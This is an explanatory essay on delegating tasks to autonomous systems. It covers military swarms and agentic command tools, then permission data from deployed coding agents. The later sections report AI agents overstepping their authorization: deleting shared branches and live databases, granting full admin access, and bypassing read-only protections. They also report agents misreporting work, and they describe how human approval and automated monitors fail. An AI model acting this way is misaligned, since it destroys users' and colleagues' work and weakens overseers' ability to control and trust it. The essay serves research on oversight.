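In delegation, the operator calls a play and the machine works out how to run it. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that this requires the operator and the machine to share a task model arranged in levels. For the levee drone, the top level might be "survey the levee". The next level would contain "fly the route", "photograph the wall" and "return to base", and the level below "fly the route" would cover height, speed and distance from houses. An operator in a hurry can call the top-level play and leave the rest to the drone. If she has more time or stronger views, she can also set the height or forbid flights over the houses.

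Both approaches need a task model, and the helicopter associate had one too. They differ in who selects the task.

| | Inferring the task | Calling a play |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Low while the inference is right, but the operator has to notice and correct mistakes | The operator has to select each play, and may not bother with its options |
| Predictability | The machine may change its behavior when she didn't expect it | She knows which play is running, though its details may still surprise her |
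| Unforeseen events | Can respond while her hands are full, if the event resembles a task in the model | Waits for her to call something else, which she can build from lower-level steps if no play fits |

Funk and Miller describe a trade-off between the operator's workload and the system's predictability. A system that adapts well to changing conditions gets its instructions either from the operator, which raises her workload, or from its software, which makes its behavior less predictable to her. They doubt that any system for complex situations can both save work and be perfectly predictable.

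Unpredictability also creates work, because the operator has to check what the software has inferred. Suppose calling a play takes her 4 seconds. If the software infers the task instead, checking its estimate takes 1 second and correcting a wrong one takes another 6. Inference saves time on average if it is right more than half the time. But if confusing behavior increases the checking time to 3 seconds, the software has to be right more than 83% of the time. If checking takes 4 seconds or more, even perfect inference saves no time. The four buttons on the helicopter panel probably helped by making the check quick.

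This counts only the operator's time. An error she doesn't notice could do harm that far outweighs the seconds she saved, which is a reason to use plays for anything she can't easily reverse.

Neither approach works well for events missing from the model. The estimator could recognize an unplanned fight because designers had written a template for one. An operator calling plays knows when none of them fits, whereas an estimator may match her unusual actions to the nearest template. But an operator under fire may not have a hand free to call a play. The helicopter's combination of inference and quick manual correction is a reasonable compromise, although the trial didn't compare it with having crews call plays.

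### One commander and more than a hundred robots

DARPA tested play-calling on a much larger scale in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program. Teams took swarms of small ground robots and drones to US Army training sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied whether supervising a swarm would overwhelm the person in charge.

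The swarm commander selected a play and made small adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, each multiday exercise used more vehicles than the one before, and the last used more than 100. Every ten minutes, the commanders reported their workload and how stressed or tired they were. In the last exercise, they also wore sensors that measured physical signs of workload.

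In Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commander still completed the missions, often in difficult temperatures and wind. The sensors were useful because a report every ten minutes could easily miss such peaks. A three-minute overload that starts at a random time would coincide with a report only 30% of the time.

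The fan-out formula from the first section helps explain how one person could manage this. Most of the saving in attention comes from giving one order to many robots. If each of 100 robots needed ten seconds of individual attention, each would have to run safely without attention for 990 seconds, or about 16 minutes. If the commander instead directs five groups of 20 and each group needs ten seconds, each group has to run alone for only 40 seconds.

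*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another interface used in OFFSET, which let the operator draw what she wanted on a touchscreen. Software turned her gestures into a target distribution, a map of how densely the robots should cover each area, and sent it to every ground robot. The robots then spread out to match it while she watched their positions and planned the next distribution. Suppose she wants 60% of the robots around a school and 40% along a road. With 50 robots, 30 would go to the school and 20 to the road. If ten broke down, the remaining 40 would split into 24 and 16 without a new order.

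Such an order, like a commander's intent, describes a desired result and leaves the method to the robots, but it doesn't include the reason. If the people she wanted to protect leave the school and walk down the road, 60% of the robots will stay around an empty building until she draws something else.

Very little of OFFSET was therefore intent inference. The commander chose the task, and the software assigned each vehicle a destination. Most of this belongs to the lower types in Holder's framework, in which the robot still has explicit orders. The exercises are good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm with explicit commands, but they provide little evidence about whether a swarm could infer what she wanted during the minutes when she was overloaded and had the least time to tell it.

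"One person" also needs some qualification. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by another OFFSET team, describes five roles that its members developed over five large field experiments: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set objectives and changed the plan but left direct command of the swarm to the operator, who also passed on information and recommended tactics. The operator therefore did much of the interpretation of the commander's intent that inference software would otherwise have to do.

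### From human control to human command

Debates about military robots often rest on the idea of meaningful human control, which has no agreed exact definition but broadly means that people should keep real control over what a weapon does. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons now refers instead to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

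Hepworth and colleagues base their alternative, meaningful human command, on the distinction between command and control in military doctrine. In Australian doctrine, control is authority over part of what subordinates do, and concerns how they carry out orders. Command is broader and includes the responsibility, authority and accountability that a commander uses to make decisions and lead. A person commanding robots sets the purpose, acceptable risk and limits, then monitors progress while the machines choose their methods. The researchers think that insisting on control holds machines back as they become more autonomous and as each person directs more of them.

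OFFSET supports part of this argument. Nobody could have steered 100 vehicles one by one, so the commander had to influence them through the choice of play and its limits. But the robots were filling in details of a known task. Mission command also expects subordinates to depart from the plan when it no longer serves its purpose, and the exercises didn't show that robots could do this.

One objection to using human command as a model for autonomous systems is that a machine can't exercise a commander's judgment. Doctrine treats disciplined initiative as a duty, and a drone can't owe anyone a duty or answer for neglecting it. Mission command also requires commanders and subordinates to trust each other. A good subordinate may recognize that an order has become pointless or wrong for reasons nobody wrote down, including some the commander would be embarrassed to have overlooked.

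The reply is that commanders never hand over all of this under mission command. They stay responsible for the results of decisions they delegate, and they can limit a robot to decisions that need little moral judgment. Human subordinates also misread intent, as Shattuck's company commanders often did. A machine with imperfect judgment can still be useful if it is reliable enough for a particular task, and that reliability can be tested.

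I find the reply persuasive for reconnaissance and much less so for weapons, but it also leaves out how errors combine.

Twenty drones that run the same model may all misread an order together, whereas if twenty officers each have a 10% chance of misreading it, about two will, and the other eighteen may notice. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern that fleets built on one or two models can fail at the same time and for the same reason.

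US policy doesn't require a person to approve every use of force. The Department of Defense's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and permits such weapons subject to the reviews and limits described in the previous section. It therefore matters a great deal whether testing can show that a system will keep to its commander's intent.

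### When a good decision looks like a misreading

In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues examined what rigorous testing and oversight can mean for software that plans, remembers and changes its own priorities. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts.

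They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and concluded that agents weaken all of them. One is that the objective stays fixed during a test. In their example, an agent coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. It may be responding to new intelligence, as the commander wants, or it may have misread her intent. Either can produce the same list of priorities, and lower levels will reassign their units to match it, so a mistake spreads before anyone notices it.

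Richard and colleagues reached this conclusion by reasoning about a scenario. They ran no experiment and could not examine classified programs. But the commander faces the same difficulty with her machine that Armstrong and Mindermann found in inferring people's goals.

Looking inside the system's records can help. Engineers can log which reports, stored notes and tools an agent used, then replay the episode with one of them changed. Suppose a commander told a group of drones to keep a bridge open for an evacuation, and they left it to watch a levee. Engineers replay the decision 20 times under each of three conditions:

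| Replay | Runs in which the drones leave the bridge |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 18 of 20 |
| Without a new report that the levee is leaking | 2 of 20 |
| Without a stored note that the commander worries about the levee | 17 of 20 |

The report evidently prompted the move, and the note had little effect. Repeating each condition matters because agents often behave differently on identical inputs, so a single replay could mislead.

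Even this doesn't settle whether the move was justified. Watching the levee served the commander's purpose if a breach would flood the road to the bridge, but not if a repair crew was already at the levee. Someone still has to compare the reason for the move with what she wanted, and Richard and colleagues found no standard test for telling acceptable adaptation from drift. Replay also takes time, so it is more useful after an exercise than during a battle.

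The agent could report its reason, as Sherman did when he wrote back to Grant. That would let the commander correct a misreading early. The helicopter's four buttons are a basic version of this. But the stated reason may not be the real one. Richard and colleagues cite research in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised automated judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. A report is therefore most useful when it includes something the commander can check, such as the time and source of the message about the levee.

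### Narrower promises and real approval

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent is reliable in one role under stated conditions, or that software will check its most serious actions against fixed rules. Those rules need to be chosen carefully. In another of their scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and reassigning the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force moves. A rule that permits reassigning units would allow both, so a commander who wanted to delegate only the first decision might delegate the second without realizing it.

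Approval can also become outdated without anyone changing the software. An agent that keeps notes from one watch to the next may pass on its guesses about what the last officer wanted along with what that officer said. The relieving officer can't tell them apart, and the tests the system passed with an empty memory no longer show how it behaves. Richard and colleagues suggest running a frozen copy of the tested system on some of the same live inputs. If their decisions differ, the agent's accumulated memory may have changed its behavior, though the live agent's decision could still be the better one.

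Requiring an officer to approve each recommendation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but they also rise when officers stop reading carefully, and recommendations come fastest when officers have the least time to check them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. An exercise could also include deliberate errors among the recommendations. If officers approve 98% of ordinary recommendations and reject 18 of 20 planted errors, they are checking what they approve. If they reject only three of the errors, the system is in practice making the decisions.

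## Records from deployed coding agents

A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on a programmer's computer in response to typed requests. Many agents ask permission before running a risky command, and their logs are the largest record of people deciding how closely to direct a machine. Unlike the simulated users in benchmarks, these people have their own aims and can get tired of questions.

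Much of the data comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code and so had an interest in the results. It published many of the figures below while explaining why it was replacing permission prompts with an automated check called auto mode.

### Approving steps and rejecting plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of proposed plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users have also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

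This suggests that people express what they want mainly through the overall plan. A programmer may care a lot about whether the agent repairs the old login page or builds a new one, but very little about which folder it lists first.

The two percentages are weak evidence for this on their own, because a plan contains many steps. Suppose people object to 3% of steps and a typical plan has 16 independent steps. They would then object to something in 39% of plans, even if they read plans no more carefully than single requests.

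Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It used a language model to list who had made each meaningful decision in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This division is close to Schneider's advice that the operator should state what to do and let the machine infer how.

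People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. They may also be giving the agent harder work, which would lead to more mistakes and therefore more interruptions.

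### Finding one dangerous command

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a study. They knew it was about coding but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89% of them.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
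|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a careful person has to read for almost three hours to find one. Some of the drop may also be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. The check's success rate didn't change with the length of the session.

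The testers weren't working on their own projects and might have read more carefully if the command could have deleted their own work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so spotting them took attention but little understanding of what anyone wanted. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how well the check identifies intent.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can do almost anything. OpenAI's alternative is a second agent that reviews risky actions. It approved 99.1% of a sample that users had already approved, which shows that it rarely blocks actions that users approve. But this is weak evidence of good judgment if those users were approving nearly everything.

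### Serving a goal without permission

An action can serve an operator's goal without her having authorized it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the branch and job examples below, adapted from the company's internal incident log. Anthropic reports that its automated check stopped the action in the billing example, which also took place inside the company. In each case, the agent pursued the right goal but took or attempted an action the user had not permitted.

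| Request | What the agent did or tried to do | What the user hadn't settled |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete branches from a shared server | Whether she meant only the copies on her own computer |
| "Cancel my job" | Delete the job with the most similar name | Which job was hers |
| Set up read-only access to billing | Grant full administrative control | Nothing, since she had said "read-only" |

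A user asked a coding agent to clean up branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project, and it did so by deleting branches from the server. The agent should have asked which ones she meant, because her request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and colleagues may still need a branch that looks old.

The user who wrote "cancel my job" had clearly asked for a cancellation, but the agent was guessing which job she meant. If the job it picked belonged to a colleague, she may have had no right to cancel it, even if she had named it herself.

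Almost anything can be evidence of a goal, including her habits, old notes or the state of the project. Suppose this evidence makes the agent 99% sure that she would like the server branches deleted. In the earlier drone example, where a mistake lost 20 points and a question lost 2, the agent would act without asking if it was more than 93% sure. If deleting a colleague's work loses 1,000 points, the threshold rises to 99.8%, so the agent would ask first.

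A high penalty gives much of the protection of a permission rule, but an overconfident agent could still pass the threshold. A strict permission rule requires the agent to wait for the operator's decision, even if it is 99.9% confident that she would approve.

Under Anthropic's check, the user's request establishes what the agent may do, and anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorized until the user approves it. The check treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. This will sometimes annoy users who meant it as a polite order, though they can correct it with one word.

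An action's danger alone doesn't show whether it was permitted. Anthropic tried a version of the check that was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

### Reading too much into a vague approval

In Anthropic's first published tests, the check blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees (0.4%). It missed nine of 52 real overreaching actions (17%), but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

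In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as covering the new one.

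Bayes' rule helps explain the mistake. Suppose 60% of people who want only light tidying would say "clean up the PR", and so would 60% of people who are happy to have the history overwritten. Hearing the phrase then doesn't change the odds that the user is in one group rather than the other. The phrase is good evidence that the user wants some cleaning up, but not of how much she would allow.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the check might let risky actions through when the user's intent was ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this independently with 128 requests. Each had a clear aim but left open what the agent should change, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable.

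| Test | Harmful or unauthorized actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's check, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic's check, real overreaching actions | 17% | 0.4%, on ordinary work |
| Anthropic's check, Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 70% of those it evaluated, 81% overall | 32% of those it evaluated |
| OpenAI's check, artificial cases of overreach | 10% | About 1%, on actions users had approved |

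On the ambiguous requests, the check blocked about 30% of the unauthorized actions it evaluated and 32% of the acceptable ones, so its decisions were almost useless for telling the two apart. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because they chose cases much harder than those in ordinary work. Their test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the check since, so the current version may do better.

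Even with a low rate of false alarms on ordinary work, a check can block mostly harmless actions if overreaching is rare. If ten in every 10,000 actions are overreaching, a check with Anthropic's error rates would stop about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be needless. This is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to do the work, or ask, but it would be much less tolerable if every block interrupted a person.

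### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real use. It had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and grade how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

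These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of those with the check, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all those with the check, which reverses the order. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve each command may do so because they are working on something fragile. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model that grades whether someone asked for an action could misread vague approvals, much as the check does. The comparison is mildly encouraging for the automated check, but the tester study is better evidence because each tester and the check judged the same command.

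### Complaints in public logs

Some programmers publish their sessions, which lets outsiders study them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for places where the developer objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118, some with more than one fault:

- In 38%, the agent broke an explicit constraint.
- In 27%, it misread what the developer wanted.
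- In 10%, it went beyond the scope of the request.

In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages, but the agent built a page with infinite scrolling.

The most common complaint was that an agent had broken a limit the developer had already stated, so better guesses about unspoken wishes wouldn't fix it. But the count probably exaggerates how common this problem is relative to small mistakes, since people are more likely to object to a broken rule than to a mistake they can easily fix themselves.

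In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm was extra work for the developer and a loss of trust. Damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes, and most of those involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by finalizing a software release without confirmation. In 91% of the cases where the logs show a fix, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The low rate of lasting damage may therefore depend on people watching the agent, which they do less when they hand over longer tasks.

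Tang and colleagues also noticed agents treating a question as permission to change code. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured how often this happens. Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions and had a simulated user continue each one by asking only questions. GPT-5.6 Terra changed files in six sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. When the user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible a change would be, the model made the change and reported that it was fully feasible.

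Some of these edits affected only comments or documents. A human checker who didn't count such edits agreed with roughly 55% of the positive verdicts, though this estimate is based on ten sessions. None of the three models was a Claude model, so the problem is not specific to Anthropic's models.

### What one sentence of permission changes

Lim and Neo also gave the agents a task that required editing a file marked read-only. With no written rule about such files, the three models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. The models may have taken the marking for a fault rather than a sign of what the user wanted. After the researchers added a written rule against editing read-only files, two models stopped bypassing the protection, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions.

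In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) removed the sentence that told the agent what it was authorized to do and left the harmless task unchanged. Claude Code's rate of overreach rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the whole benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, and agents built to ask before continuing overreached less than more permissive ones.

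Qu and colleagues conclude that the agents were matching the wording of the permission instead of working out the limits of the task. *SNARE* (2026), which builds on their definition of overreach, reports that the same kind of overreach can appear or vanish depending on whether the user grants permission, refuses it or doesn't mention it. An operator can therefore prevent a lot of overreach with one sentence, but only if she thinks of the limit beforehand. A test that always states the limit will make an agent look better at inferring limits than it is.

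Agents could ask when they lack permission, but they seldom do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 public coding-agent sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted or pushed back in about half. Many of those objections were reports that the code didn't work, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how often the agent misread intent.

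Anthropic reported that Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it, but Baumann and colleagues found slightly more interruptions than questions. Both findings may be correct, because Baumann's users were open-source developers who had chosen to log their sessions, while Anthropic's were a much broader group. The public studies also share data. Tang and colleagues took over a quarter of their sessions from SWE-chat, and Lim and Neo took all of theirs from it, so agreement among the three studies is weaker support than it would be if their samples were separate.

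### Erased databases and files

News reports cover more dramatic incidents. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. Mallett also wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased a finished season.

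Some losses have little to do with misread intent. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes another loss to a technical mistake with junctions (links from one folder to another). An agent with permission to erase a test database can still destroy the live one if it mistakes which one it is connected to.

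News reports can't show how common such losses are, because nobody writes about sessions in which nothing went wrong. But the nine-second deletion points to a weakness in how experienced users supervise agents. They watch and interrupt, which works when a mistake is slow or reversible, but a person who looks away to answer a message will miss a deletion that fast.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. They would probably do this better if they saw one such approval request a week instead of 50 in a session, but even the testers who had seen few requests approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.
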